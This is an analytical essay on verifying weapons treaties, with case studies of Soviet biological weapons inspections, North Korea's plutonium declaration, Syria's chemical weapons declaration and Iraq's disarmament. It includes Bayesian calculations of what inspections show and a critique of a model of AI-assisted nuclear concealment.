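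One of the sites the Russians chose was a Pfizer factory at Vigo, Indiana. The US Army had built it during the Second World War to produce anthrax bombs and later sold it, and Pfizer used it to make antibiotics. By several accounts, the Russian visitors treated the old buildings and tanks as signs that the United States had kept a weapons capability. Their suspicion may have been tactical, but American visitors, with better reason, were drawing similar conclusions from similar equipment in Russia.

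The process stalled over the military sites. In an interview for the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011), David Franz, an American army scientist, recalled bargaining in Moscow in October 1994 over how many laboratories each side could see, how many inspectors could come and what the hosts could cover up. He thought the Americans had tried to force confessions when they should have sent more scientists to work through a shared problem. That might have helped with Biopreparat's civilian researchers, but it seems less likely to have opened Compound 19, which the Russian military kept closed. The talks gradually ended in the mid-1990s without any visit to a Russian military site under the agreement.

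Kazakhstan shows how much visitors' ability to learn about a site depended on the host government. In 1995, the newly independent country let American specialists into the Stepnogorsk plant, and it then accepted their help in dismantling it. The visitors could see production halls, test equipment and bunkers together, and nobody tried to explain them away. In Russia, visitors could establish that a building existed, how large its tanks were and whether it was making anything that month, but not the tanks' purpose five years earlier or what was happening at the sites that stayed closed.

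### What an inspector can learn from a fermenter

Those limits came partly from Russian obstruction and partly from the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare 24 weapons technologies on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether both uses rely on the same research and production methods, how states deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it between the two uses. Integration is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors need to see more when military and civilian uses look alike, and if the technology is also widespread, they learn more secrets unrelated to the treaty.

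Fermenters like those at Stepnogorsk and Vigo do badly on both. They are steel tanks in which microbes grow in warm, stirred broth, and industry uses them to make antibiotics, enzymes, vaccines and beer. During the Sverdlovsk epidemic, clinics gave a live anthrax vaccine to most of the 59,000 people eligible for it. A factory that makes such a vaccine has to grow a weakened strain of anthrax, and it could grow a lethal strain in the same tank. An inspector who finds anthrax there still has to determine which strain it is, and one who finds the tank empty and sterile learns only that someone cleaned it.

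Inspectors cannot account for bacteria as they do for nuclear material. They can weigh the uranium that enters and leaves a plant, and a shortfall means that some is missing. Bacteria multiply, so a state that gives up all but one vial can regrow its entire stock. Inspectors therefore have to look for suspicious features of the plant itself, such as tanks far too large for the product on sale or a blast chamber next to the vaccine line. But these features can have innocent explanations, since Soviet planners often built plants too large for demand, and researchers working on defences against germ weapons have reasons to test aerosols.

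Around 2000, a Pentagon agency bought a small fermenter and other equipment on the open market and assembled a working germ plant in the Nevada desert to learn what signs would reveal such a plant. The team grew only harmless relatives of the anthrax bacterium, and Washington regarded the project as defensive and legal. A foreign inspector who found the plant would have had to rely on American assurances that its purpose was defensive.

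Integration explains why even an innocent owner might refuse entry. A drug company's production strain and growing conditions may be worth more than the building, and a teaspoon-sized sample could reveal them. Nuclear inspection carried a narrower risk. Vaynman and Volpe found that in 1967 West German officials worried about espionage against their nuclear industry but did not mention risks to other industries or to their armed forces.

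Vaynman and Volpe therefore put modern biotechnology in a "dead zone", together with drones and cyber weapons, where they expect attempts at arms control to fail. The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they call flawed because of its verification problems. Their classification is open to question because they place chemical weapons in an easier category for having had only a niche military role, yet they say the same of biological weapons, and the chemical industry is at least as widespread as biotechnology. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 includes inspections, so these are evidently possible despite a large civilian industry. The more important difference may be that a chemical arsenal requires tonnes of particular ingredients, which inspectors can trace.

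### The protocol of 2001

In 1991 the parties to the biological weapons treaty asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was technically possible. The group examined 21 measures, from satellite surveillance and reading scientific journals to interviews, medical examinations, sampling and permanent instruments inside plants. In 1993 it reported that some of them would help, to varying degrees. A special conference the next year took the report as a good basis for more work, but the United Nations (1994) recorded that technical questions remained about the identity, types and quantities of agents, the terms the treaty uses to define a violation.

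Negotiators then spent six years on a binding protocol. The chairman's 210-page draft of March 2001 would have required states to declare certain facilities and accept regular visits to them by an international organisation. It would also have allowed investigations of suspicious sites. In July the Bush administration rejected both the draft and the approach behind it, and the negotiations collapsed. The administration argued that the protocol would not improve compliance and would put American defence and commercial secrets at risk.

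Opponents also feared false assurance. A cheating state would keep its programme away from declared plants, or clean them before a visit, and would then point to its good record. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has a secret programme, and that visits would expose such a programme one time in ten. Assume too that they never accuse an innocent state. After a clean round of visits, the chance of a secret programme is

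(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 0.18.

The visits have told the official almost nothing.

Supporters of the protocol, Meselson among them, could defend visits even if most cheats would escape them. Biopreparat had depended on large, well-equipped plants with a civilian explanation. If inspectors could visit such plants, a cheating state would have to build hidden ones, which cost more and are harder to staff. Failing to declare a plant would itself have broken the protocol, so inspectors who found an undeclared plant would not have had to prove what it was for.

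The deterrence formula can include that burden. With the same gain of 10 and loss of 30 as before, and a one-in-ten chance of detection, cheating is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30, or 6. The risk of detection alone would not deter this state, but the visits would if going underground made cheating worth at least 6 less.

The Soviet case slightly favours partial checking. Visits in the 1970s would have made Biopreparat's cover harder to maintain and shown Soviet scientists that the American programme was over. They would probably not have exposed the Soviet programme, given how the hosts explained away what visitors saw in 1991. The objection that partial checks give false assurance is weaker than it seems, because the treaty already lets every party claim to comply without any check. The risk of exposing secrets is a more serious objection, and managed access can reduce it only by letting hosts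 hide more.

### Geneva in 2026

Formal work on verification resumed after 2022, when the parties created a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a result. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) recorded that the group's December 2025 session ended without the final report it was meant to adopt.

By February 2026 the members agreed that the treaty's next review conference, in 2027, should set up an open-ended group on compliance and verification. They disagreed about what it should discuss. Some delegations insisted that no effective system could rest on voluntary measures, while others wanted to consider both voluntary and binding ones. The United States proposed looking only at the ban and the duty to destroy stocks. Other states wanted to check every obligation, including the promise to share peaceful biotechnology,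 which many developing countries care about more than inspections.

On 21 August the Dutch delegate offered a compromise on part of this, under which the new group would discuss prohibited activities, agents and toxins with their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. A United Nations transcript shows that the meeting accepted it without objection. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5 per cent of the whole draft report. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and any state may withdraw its consent to individual paragraphs if the whole report fails. The unsettled parts include old disputes over export controls, which NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes as still deeply contested.

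The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Dando and Whitby (2025) thought the treaty was unlikely to be strengthened quickly, and expected that any eventual system would need declarations, visits and inspections similar to those for chemical weapons. Even a successful December session would only ask the review conference to create a group that could discuss these measures.

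## North Korea in 1992 and Syria after 2013: false declarations tested by samples

The Biological Weapons Convention did not require the Soviet Union to declare its plants, so outsiders had no official list to check. Nuclear and chemical inspectors start from such a declaration. North Korea in 1992 and Syria in 2013 each joined an inspection system and declared much that was true but left out the rest. In both cases, laboratories found traces of material that did not fit the declaration.

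### Balancing the books

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Its basic method, material accountancy, works like a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 20 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg, ships 95 kg and has 22 kg left at the end. That leaves 3 kg unaccounted for. But scales and chemical analyses are never exact, so even an honest plant's books rarely balance. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 kg, an honest plant will show a gap of 3 kg or more about 7 per cent of the time. Inspectors who raise the alarm at a gap of 3.3 kg or more will wrongly accuse 5 per cent of honest plants and will detect a diversion of 8 kg about 99 per cent of the time.

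The agency defines a significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kg, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb after losses in manufacture. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kg of uranium-235. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) cites an agency target of detecting a significant diversion with a probability of about 90 per cent.

The agency also aims to detect a diversion within one month if the plutonium or highly enriched uranium is ready to use, within three months if it is still inside spent reactor fuel, and within a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. Even a detection that meets these goals can come too late for a response. The agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so an alarm on day 30 might come after the parts were finished.

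At a large plant, accountancy alone cannot meet these goals. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a 1 per cent measurement error, the standard deviation is 80 kg. With the false alarm rate still at 5 per cent, inspectors would detect the loss of 8 kg only about 6 per cent of the time. If they did the accounts monthly, they would detect an 8 kg loss within one month about 33 per cent of the time. But with twelve tests a year, an honest plant would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The agency therefore adds seals, cameras and continuous measurements.

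Accountancy also needs an honest opening figure. It can show that material has left the books, but not that someone never entered it.

### North Korea's 90 grams

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but brought its inspection agreement into force only in April 1992. The next month it declared seven sites, including a reactor at Yongbyon and what it called a radiochemical laboratory, which was actually a plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. It also declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single run.

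The plutonium North Korea declared was about 1 per cent of a significant quantity. American intelligence suspected there was more, because the reactor had shut down for many weeks in 1989, long enough to replace much of its fuel. To test that suspicion against the declaration, inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant with cloth and took samples of the plutonium and the liquid waste.

One test measured how long ago the plutonium had been separated from spent fuel. Reactor plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again. The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. A single run should therefore have left plutonium of a single age, but the samples indicated separations in at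 least three years, 1989, 1990 and 1991. A smear that mixes old and new dust gives a misleading average, so the analysts needed several samples to tell the dates apart.

Another test compared the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 in North Korea's separated plutonium and in its waste. This ratio rises the longer fuel stays in a reactor. Reprocessing never extracts all the plutonium, and what remains in the waste has the same ratio as what was extracted. In North Korea the ratios did not match. The plutonium and the waste had apparently come from different fuel, so there was other plutonium and other waste that the inspectors had not seen.

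North Korean officials offered explanations, including an earlier laboratory experiment, but the agency did not find them convincing. The officials had apparently not expected dust analysis to reveal so much. But neither test could show how much plutonium had been separated, because the dust would indicate the same dates whether each of three separations produced 100 grams or three kilograms.

### Two waste sites and a demand for access

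The waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated. Separating plutonium produces large volumes of intensely radioactive liquid, and its quantity and composition show roughly how much fuel the plant has dissolved. The waste is also harder to hide than the plutonium, because it needs shielded tanks, while a few kilograms of plutonium would fit in a suitcase.

American satellite photographs showed two places at Yongbyon where North Korea might have put such waste. One, near a research reactor, was an old store that workers had covered with earth and planted with trees. The other was a building near the separation plant. Earlier photographs showed a lower floor under construction, but by the time inspectors visited in 1992, earth hid that floor and their hosts told them there was no basement. North Korea said both places were military sites unconnected with its nuclear work.

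In February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of the two sites. The agency's agreements allow such inspections when routine inspections and the state's information are not enough for the agency to do its job. The agency had never demanded one from an unwilling state. It had carried out special inspections in Romania the year before, but at the invitation of the new post-communist government. American officials showed the photographs to the agency's board, which gave North Korea a month to comply.

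North Korea refused, objecting that the agency was using intelligence from a hostile power to get into military bases. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board reported North Korea to the United Nations Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no penalty. After talks with Washington, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

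In the spring of 1994, North Korea removed about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor without letting inspectors select and label the ones they needed. Measuring those rods could have shown whether they were the original fuel or replacements loaded in 1989, but only if inspectors knew where each one had been in the reactor. The loss of that record was more damaging than the refusal of access because the record could not be recovered, while a later government could still open the sites.

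In October 1994 the United States and North Korea agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. North Korea would not have to settle the questions about its past until the reactor project was well advanced. The deal rewarded a state that had been caught, but the freeze also covered the 25 to 30 kg of plutonium in the unloaded rods. Most estimates of what North Korea might already have hidden ran up to about 10 kg.

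The deal collapsed after 2002, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. In 2008 it gave American officials about 18,000 pages of operating records, and analysts reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium on the paper. Nobody has established how much plutonium North Korea separated before 1992.

### The Additional Protocol

The agency decided to stop concentrating on declared material because of the North Korean case and the discovery of a hidden Iraqi programme in 1991. In the mid-1990s it began taking swipe samples routinely under its existing powers. It needed new legal authority for wider access, so in 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol that states could add to their inspection agreements.

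A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts, and the purpose of every building at a nuclear site. Inspectors can usually visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also take samples elsewhere in the country to resolve a question. The state may use managed access to protect commercial and security secrets.

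The change also makes a refusal of access stronger evidence of cheating. A special inspection amounts to a public accusation, which gives even an innocent government a reason to resist. Under the protocol, inspectors routinely visit unexpected buildings, so a request implies less suspicion and an innocent state loses less by agreeing.

By the end of 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 countries, but it is voluntary and North Korea never accepted it. If it had been in force there in 1992, inspectors would have had a stronger right to enter the suspected waste building but no power to make the guards open the door.

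Even special inspections remained politically difficult. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria that the United States identified as a nearly finished nuclear reactor. Inspectors who visited the next year found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli missiles and refused further visits. The agency never demanded a special inspection, but in 2011 its board found that Syria had breached its obligations by building an undeclared reactor.

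### Syria's 1,300 tonnes

In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and the government of Bashar al-Assad agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections, helped Syria prepare its declaration. Syria submitted it on 23 October, according to OPCW (2023).

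Much of Syria's declaration was true. Syria declared 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to al-bab (2025), a website on Arab politics. The declared stockpile came to about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Removal of all declared chemicals from Syria a major achievement*, 2014). Moving it to the coast during a civil war took until 23 June 2014, when the last 7.2 per cent left the country (OPCW-UN Joint Mission, 2014). Other states then destroyed the chemicals. By August 2025 inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities (OPCW, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, 2025).

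All these figures cover only what Syria had declared, and omissions soon appeared. The Trench's *Syria* notes that the declaration at first left out 200 tonnes of mustard agent, which Syria said it had destroyed in March 2013, before joining the treaty. In 2014 Syria added a programme on ricin, a plant toxin. That April, the OPCW set up a group of specialists, the Declaration Assessment Team, to investigate the gaps.

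Samples were used to test Syria's declaration, as they had been in North Korea. Sarin and the related agent VX break down in stages, and some of the products have few other likely sources. Chemists can therefore find evidence of an agent on a wall or in a drain long after the agent has gone. In 2015 inspectors reported traces of sarin and VX at a military research site where Syria had declared no such work. Syria had first declared four agents and added a fifth after consultations, according to al-bab (2020). Almost three years into the process, it had still not adequately explained the presence of four agents in the samples.

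Some omissions may have been honest mistakes, since a government at war keeps poor records and officials in a secret programme may not know about all of it. But Syria often amended its declaration only after inspectors asked about a specific gap. Honest officials who find old files will sometimes report them before anyone asks, so a government that admits only what inspectors have already found has probably held other things back.

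### Sarin after disarmament

Sarin attacks continued after the declared stockpile was gone. In April 2020 OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian government for two sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out that Syria must either have kept some sarin or started making it again. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW also blamed the government for a sarin attack that killed civilians in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The government denied using chemical weapons, and Russia disputed the investigators' methods.

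In the Khan Shaykhun case, Syria's own declaration helped the investigators. Syria had surrendered its stock of DF, a chemical it used to make sarin, and inspectors had kept samples. Laboratories found unusual impurities in this DF and matching ones in the sarin residues from the town. The investigators concluded that the sarin had most likely been made with DF from Syria's original stockpile. Thieves could have taken some of that DF, so the match did not establish who had dropped the bomb. The investigators relied on other evidence to determine that, including the crater and aircraft movements.

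In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks and any remaining weapons, and to resolve the gaps in its declaration. Syria did none of these things, and in April 2021 it lost its voting rights in the organisation. A government fighting for survival was unlikely to give up a weapon to keep its vote. The United States had responded to the attacks on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and Douma in 2018 with air strikes, which punished the attacks but did not uncover the remaining stock.

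### What inspectors have learned since December 2024

After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government invited the inspectors back, and they started work in March 2025. Besides the 26 sites Syria had declared, they had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved in chemical weapons work, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations and judged that at least four might have to be declared. They had resolved seven of the 26 issues raised since 2014. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

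In August 2025 inspectors took samples from decaying buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product. Samples taken in January 2026 contained another agent. In early May a team went to undeclared sites in the northern coastal and central areas of Syria and found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets (more than 70 in total, according to a Reuters report quoted by al-bab, 2026), along with other chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The finds also included sarin ingredients, as well as hexamine, an additive used in Syria's version of sarin. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

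In June Syria declared another production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a newly found chemical used to make nerve agents. The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July. In August, according to the UN's *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014. Searches continue, and SANA, the Syrian state news agency, reported that early in November a team identified equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons.

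At a Security Council meeting in June, Russia urged careful checks of the finds and repeated that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself. In September it accused the OPCW's staff of prolonging the case for ten years to put pressure on Syria. The new Syrian government has an interest in blaming the old one, but inspectors had found the bombs at undeclared sites and later checked the declared stock against what was in storage. These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that the inspectors had invented the gaps.

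The new government's cooperation made much of this possible. It has opened sites and made former weapons specialists available for interview. Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* reports that the government has also handed over more than 100,000 documents. Samples had shown for a decade that Syria's declaration was wrong, but inspectors needed people and documents from inside the programme to find the weapons.

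Evidence can disappear even when the host government cooperates. In January 2026 inspectors went to see 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo and found them gone. According to the Syrian Observer's *Syria Advances in Eradicating the Chemical Weapons Legacy and Deepening International Cooperation*, the government said that the cylinders were old and empty, and that workers had removed and scrapped them after a lapse in coordination. This may well be true, but few people would have believed it from Assad. Israeli air strikes on suspected sites have also made the search harder. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Arms Control Today he did not expect Syria ever to have a completely accurate declaration.

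### Why a false declaration helps the inspector

North Korea might have been harder to catch if its declaration had been less precise. It said it had separated 90 grams of plutonium once, which allowed only one age and one isotopic ratio in the dust, so a few smear samples could contradict it. Had it said only that it had done some research on plutonium, dust of almost any age would have been compatible with the claim.

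The benefit shows up in Bayes' rule. Suppose again that in 5 per cent of cases a state is cheating. If the declaration is true, laboratory error or contamination might produce three apparent dates one time in a hundred. If it is false, the samples might show them half the time. After such a result, the probability of cheating is

(0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.72.

The monitoring system in the earlier example had a 10 per cent false alarm rate, so an alarm raised the same 5 per cent probability of cheating to only 30 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a precise claim does make innocent explanations of contrary evidence less likely, which makes that evidence stronger.

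A state can weaken this advantage by amending its declaration. When inspectors reveal a laboratory result, the state learns what its next account has to explain. Inspectors therefore do better to get detailed written answers about who handled which material, where and when, before they disclose what the samples contain. This is harder for an international organisation, because its members will not act until it shows them evidence, and the inspected state is one of those members.

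States also have reasons to make precise declarations despite the risk. Inspection agreements require figures, and a state that admits nothing cannot explain traces that inspectors might find anyway. A partial admission can account for the dust in a plant or the chemicals in a warehouse, but only if the state correctly guesses what inspectors can measure, which North Korea failed to do with plutonium. A contradiction can also come from a clerical error or a lost record, as Iraq later found when inspectors refused to believe a largely true declaration.

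### AI and the race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog argue that AI may help states hide nuclear programmes sooner than it helps inspectors find them. Companies keep improving general-purpose AI models for commercial reasons, and a model that is good at engineering could also advise a weapons programme. It might replace scarce specialists or, combined with 3D printing, reduce the suspicious imports that have exposed past programmes. Inspectors, by contrast, have tended to get better tools in bursts after a crisis, as they did after Iraq in 1991.

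Their model gives concealment a score of 20 in 2025 and detection a score of 50. Concealment then rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. Detection gains 5 points in the third year and 4 in the seventh. In a more ambitious "moonshot", it gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six. States attempt secret programmes at an average rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. Detection is almost certain while its score is well ahead and falls towards 10 per cent once concealment leads. A further version lets the rate of attempts rise up to fourfold when concealment is far ahead. The expected numbers of undetected attempts over ten years are:

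| Doubling time for concealment | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, more attempts | Moonshot, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Better detection works well against slow improvements in concealment, but it hardly works against the fastest ones unless it also discourages states from trying. Allison and Herzog conclude that if AI progresses very fast, governments would have to restrict the technology itself or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

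These results depend almost entirely on when the two scores cross. With a constant rate of attempts, each year in which concealment leads adds about 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, undetected attempts, so the figure of 0.40 means that concealment leads for nearly nine of the ten years. The crossing date follows from scores and growth rates that Allison and Herzog chose because they seemed plausible, and they present the model as a way to organise the question, not as a forecast.

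The paper takes its seven-month doubling time from the pace of progress in AI, but nobody has shown that the ability to hide a nuclear plant improves at the same rate. It supports its rate of attempts partly by counting secret programmes discovered since 1991, which leaves out any that nobody found. It also claims that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but its own formula gives a reduction of only about 6 per cent, because the share of attempts that escape detection falls from 90 to 85 per cent. The model also leaves out false alarms, although AI that searches more satellite images and trade records will find more innocent oddities.

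The evidence for the argument is therefore mostly indirect. General AI capabilities have improved rapidly and inspection agencies have usually changed slowly, but Allison and Herzog cite no case in which a state used AI to hide a nuclear programme. They acknowledge Montgomery's (2025) counterargument that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into such programmes, and reply that AI is easier to adopt than specialised machinery because many people already use it. That seems right for design and planning, but building and running a reactor or an enrichment plant still takes materials, machinery and time.

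North Korea's mistake suggests that AI could help a cheating state most with writing its false declaration. Using a capable model, North Korean officials could have learned about americium dating and written a declaration that fitted the samples inspectors were likely to take. AI could also help design the bomb, which a state can do in small laboratories and which outsiders already find hard to observe. But it could not have stopped plutonium-241 from decaying or made the waste from thousands of fuel rods disappear. Inspectors would still have had physical evidence to look for, but they would have needed access to the waste sites even more because the declaration would have contained fewer mistakes.

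## Iraq, 1991–2003: a disarmed state that could not prove it

Like North Korea and Syria, Iraq began with a false declaration. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed most of the weapons it had not declared, so its later claim to have none was largely true. Inspectors could not confirm the claim, and most governments did not believe it. In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded to remove weapons that Iraq had destroyed almost twelve years earlier.

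### Destroying the weapons and the evidence

In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. United Nations Security Council Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire, forbade Iraq to have nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency was to check the nuclear ban, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), was to check the rest. The Arms Control Association notes that the resolution placed the burden of proof on Iraq, which had to declare everything so that inspectors could verify it. In return, the Security Council could lift the sanctions that were ruining Iraq's economy. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2023) pointed out in a lecture on Iraqi records that nothing obliged the Council to do so. Several of its members had just fought a war against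 Iraq.

Iraq's weapons scientists recommended declaring everything, since they could hardly hide programmes with thousands of employees. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, ran the programmes and overruled them. According to Braut-Hegghammer, he chose to declare only what he thought outsiders already knew. Outsiders knew a lot about the chemical weapons and missiles that Iraq had used against Iran in the 1980s, but much less about its nuclear and biological work. The plan soon failed when inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying away equipment that could only have been for making nuclear weapons.

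The searches were more thorough than Saddam had expected, and in July 1991 he told Kamel to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons. Only a handful of officials knew, according to *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter in the report of the commission President George W. Bush appointed to examine the failure of American intelligence. Iraq also destroyed records that could later have proved it had destroyed the weapons. According to a CIA review quoted in Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors* (2025), Iraq had falsely denied having these programmes and hoped to make the denial true before anyone could contradict it. At Rashdiya, where scientists had worked on centrifuges for enriching uranium, workers stripped the building to its frame, removed the topsoil and rebuilt the site without detectable traces of uranium.

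Inspectors could have counted the weapons if they had watched Iraq destroy them. A pit full of smashed bombs shows that Iraq destroyed those bombs, but not how many it once had. Iraq eventually declared 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with biological agents. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country. Its report, *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), concluded that Iraq had destroyed all the warheads and at least 132 of the bombs. The group was unsure of the original total, and fragments of up to 25 more bombs may still have been in the ground. In captivity, Saddam acknowledged that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake.

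Iraq had not given up everything in 1991. It kept a biological weapons plant at Al Hakam, passed it off as a pesticide and protein plant, and greatly enlarged it between 1992 and 1994. The Survey Group judged that Iraq abandoned the programme in late 1995, and the plant was destroyed under UN supervision in 1996.

### Kamel's defection

On 7 August 1995 Kamel fled to Jordan after a family quarrel. A few weeks earlier, Iraq had admitted to a biological weapons programme but denied loading any agents into weapons. Kamel told UN and American interviewers about the biological warheads, a rushed attempt to build a nuclear bomb in 1990 and a secret purchasing network in Europe. He also told the UN interviewers that he had ordered the weapons destroyed after the war. That part of his testimony became public only in the weeks before the 2003 invasion.

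Iraqi officials did not know how much Kamel would reveal, so they decided to reveal material first. As Pauly recounts, they packed boxes with documents, microfiches, videotapes and leftover centrifuge materials, locked them in a henhouse on Kamel's chicken farm and hinted to inspectors that they should look there. This let them blame Kamel for hiding it all. The CIA review later called the episode a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and concluded that major concealment had ended that year.

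At the time it had the opposite effect. Inspectors learned what Iraq had made before 1991, but they also learned that Iraq had lied to them for four years and might have continued without Kamel. Each true admission made the next one harder to believe. According to *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020), Iraq's leaders were unlikely to get sanctions lifted if they revealed more, and could not get them lifted if they kept denying.

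Even a decision to cooperate was hard to carry out. Braut-Hegghammer found that ministers spent hours pleading with their own staff to believe the order was genuine. Many staff ignored it. Some hid centrifuge designs and similar documents, in a few cases in their gardens, because they hoped to profit from them or were waiting for a new government. An inspector who found these documents could not easily have told whether a scientist had kept them privately or for the state.

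### The palaces and the last inspections

After the henhouse discovery, UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq had hidden things and who had done it. The investigation led inspectors to the Special Security Organization, which had concealed weapons material and also guarded Saddam. It also led them to presidential palaces large enough to hide weapons work. Iraq repeatedly delayed or blocked their searches.

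Two discoveries in 1998 added to the suspicion. In June, American tests detected traces of the nerve agent VX on fragments of an old missile warhead, although Iraq denied ever putting VX into weapons. In July, inspectors found Iraqi air force documents suggesting that Iraq had used far fewer chemical munitions against Iran than analysts had thought, so more might be left. Iraqi officials would not let the inspectors keep the documents. Both discoveries concerned events before 1991, but the commission reports that American analysts took them as evidence that Iraq was still hiding parts of its chemical weapons capability.

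By then Iraq had little reason to expect a reward for cooperating. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In August 1998 Iraq announced that it would stop cooperating, and in October a new American law made Saddam's overthrow official policy. After months of threats and reversals, the inspectors left in December, and American and British aircraft then bombed military and security sites.

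Under threat of invasion, Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002. Hans Blix, who had headed the nuclear agency during the dispute with North Korea, led them. In December Iraq submitted what it called a full and complete declaration, which reviewers dismissed as an incomplete rehash of old information. Iraq was also still giving the UN a false account of how it had disposed of biological agents in 1991, and the officials responsible admitted this only several months after the war.

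In January 2003 Blix told the Security Council that Iraq had "on the whole cooperated rather well", though he doubted that it had genuinely accepted disarmament. According to MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003), he added that his inspectors had not claimed in their reports that banned weapons remained. By then they had investigated every suspected production site that the United States and Britain had named. But they did find that a new missile, the Al Samud II, exceeded the range limit. Iraq was still destroying these missiles when the inspectors left in March, shortly before the invasion.

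The Survey Group found a few old chemical munitions but no stockpile, and no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme or chemical weapons production after 1991. It also found designs for missiles with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometres and undeclared laboratories where the intelligence service tested poisons. It concluded that Saddam had wanted to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended. In Weissenberger's terms, Iraq was a deterrable state that had mostly been deterred.

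### Why a disarmed state obstructed inspectors

One explanation, known as deterrence by doubt, is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. Senior Iraqi officials told the Survey Group that Iran was their main enemy, and Saddam believed chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s. The Survey Group judged that he felt a need to bluff, which made full disclosure seem too dangerous. In June 2004 Saddam told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about American retaliation for keeping inspectors out. Even his own generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, and many still thought he was holding some back.

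Saddam's government spent years telling the world, including Iran, that the weapons were gone, which counts against this explanation. Pauly studied captured documents and recordings of Saddam's meetings and found no new evidence of a bluff aimed at Iran or at enemies within Iraq. Saddam's statement in captivity deserves some weight, but a defeated leader might well prefer to be seen as a strategist guarding his country than to admit he had miscalculated.

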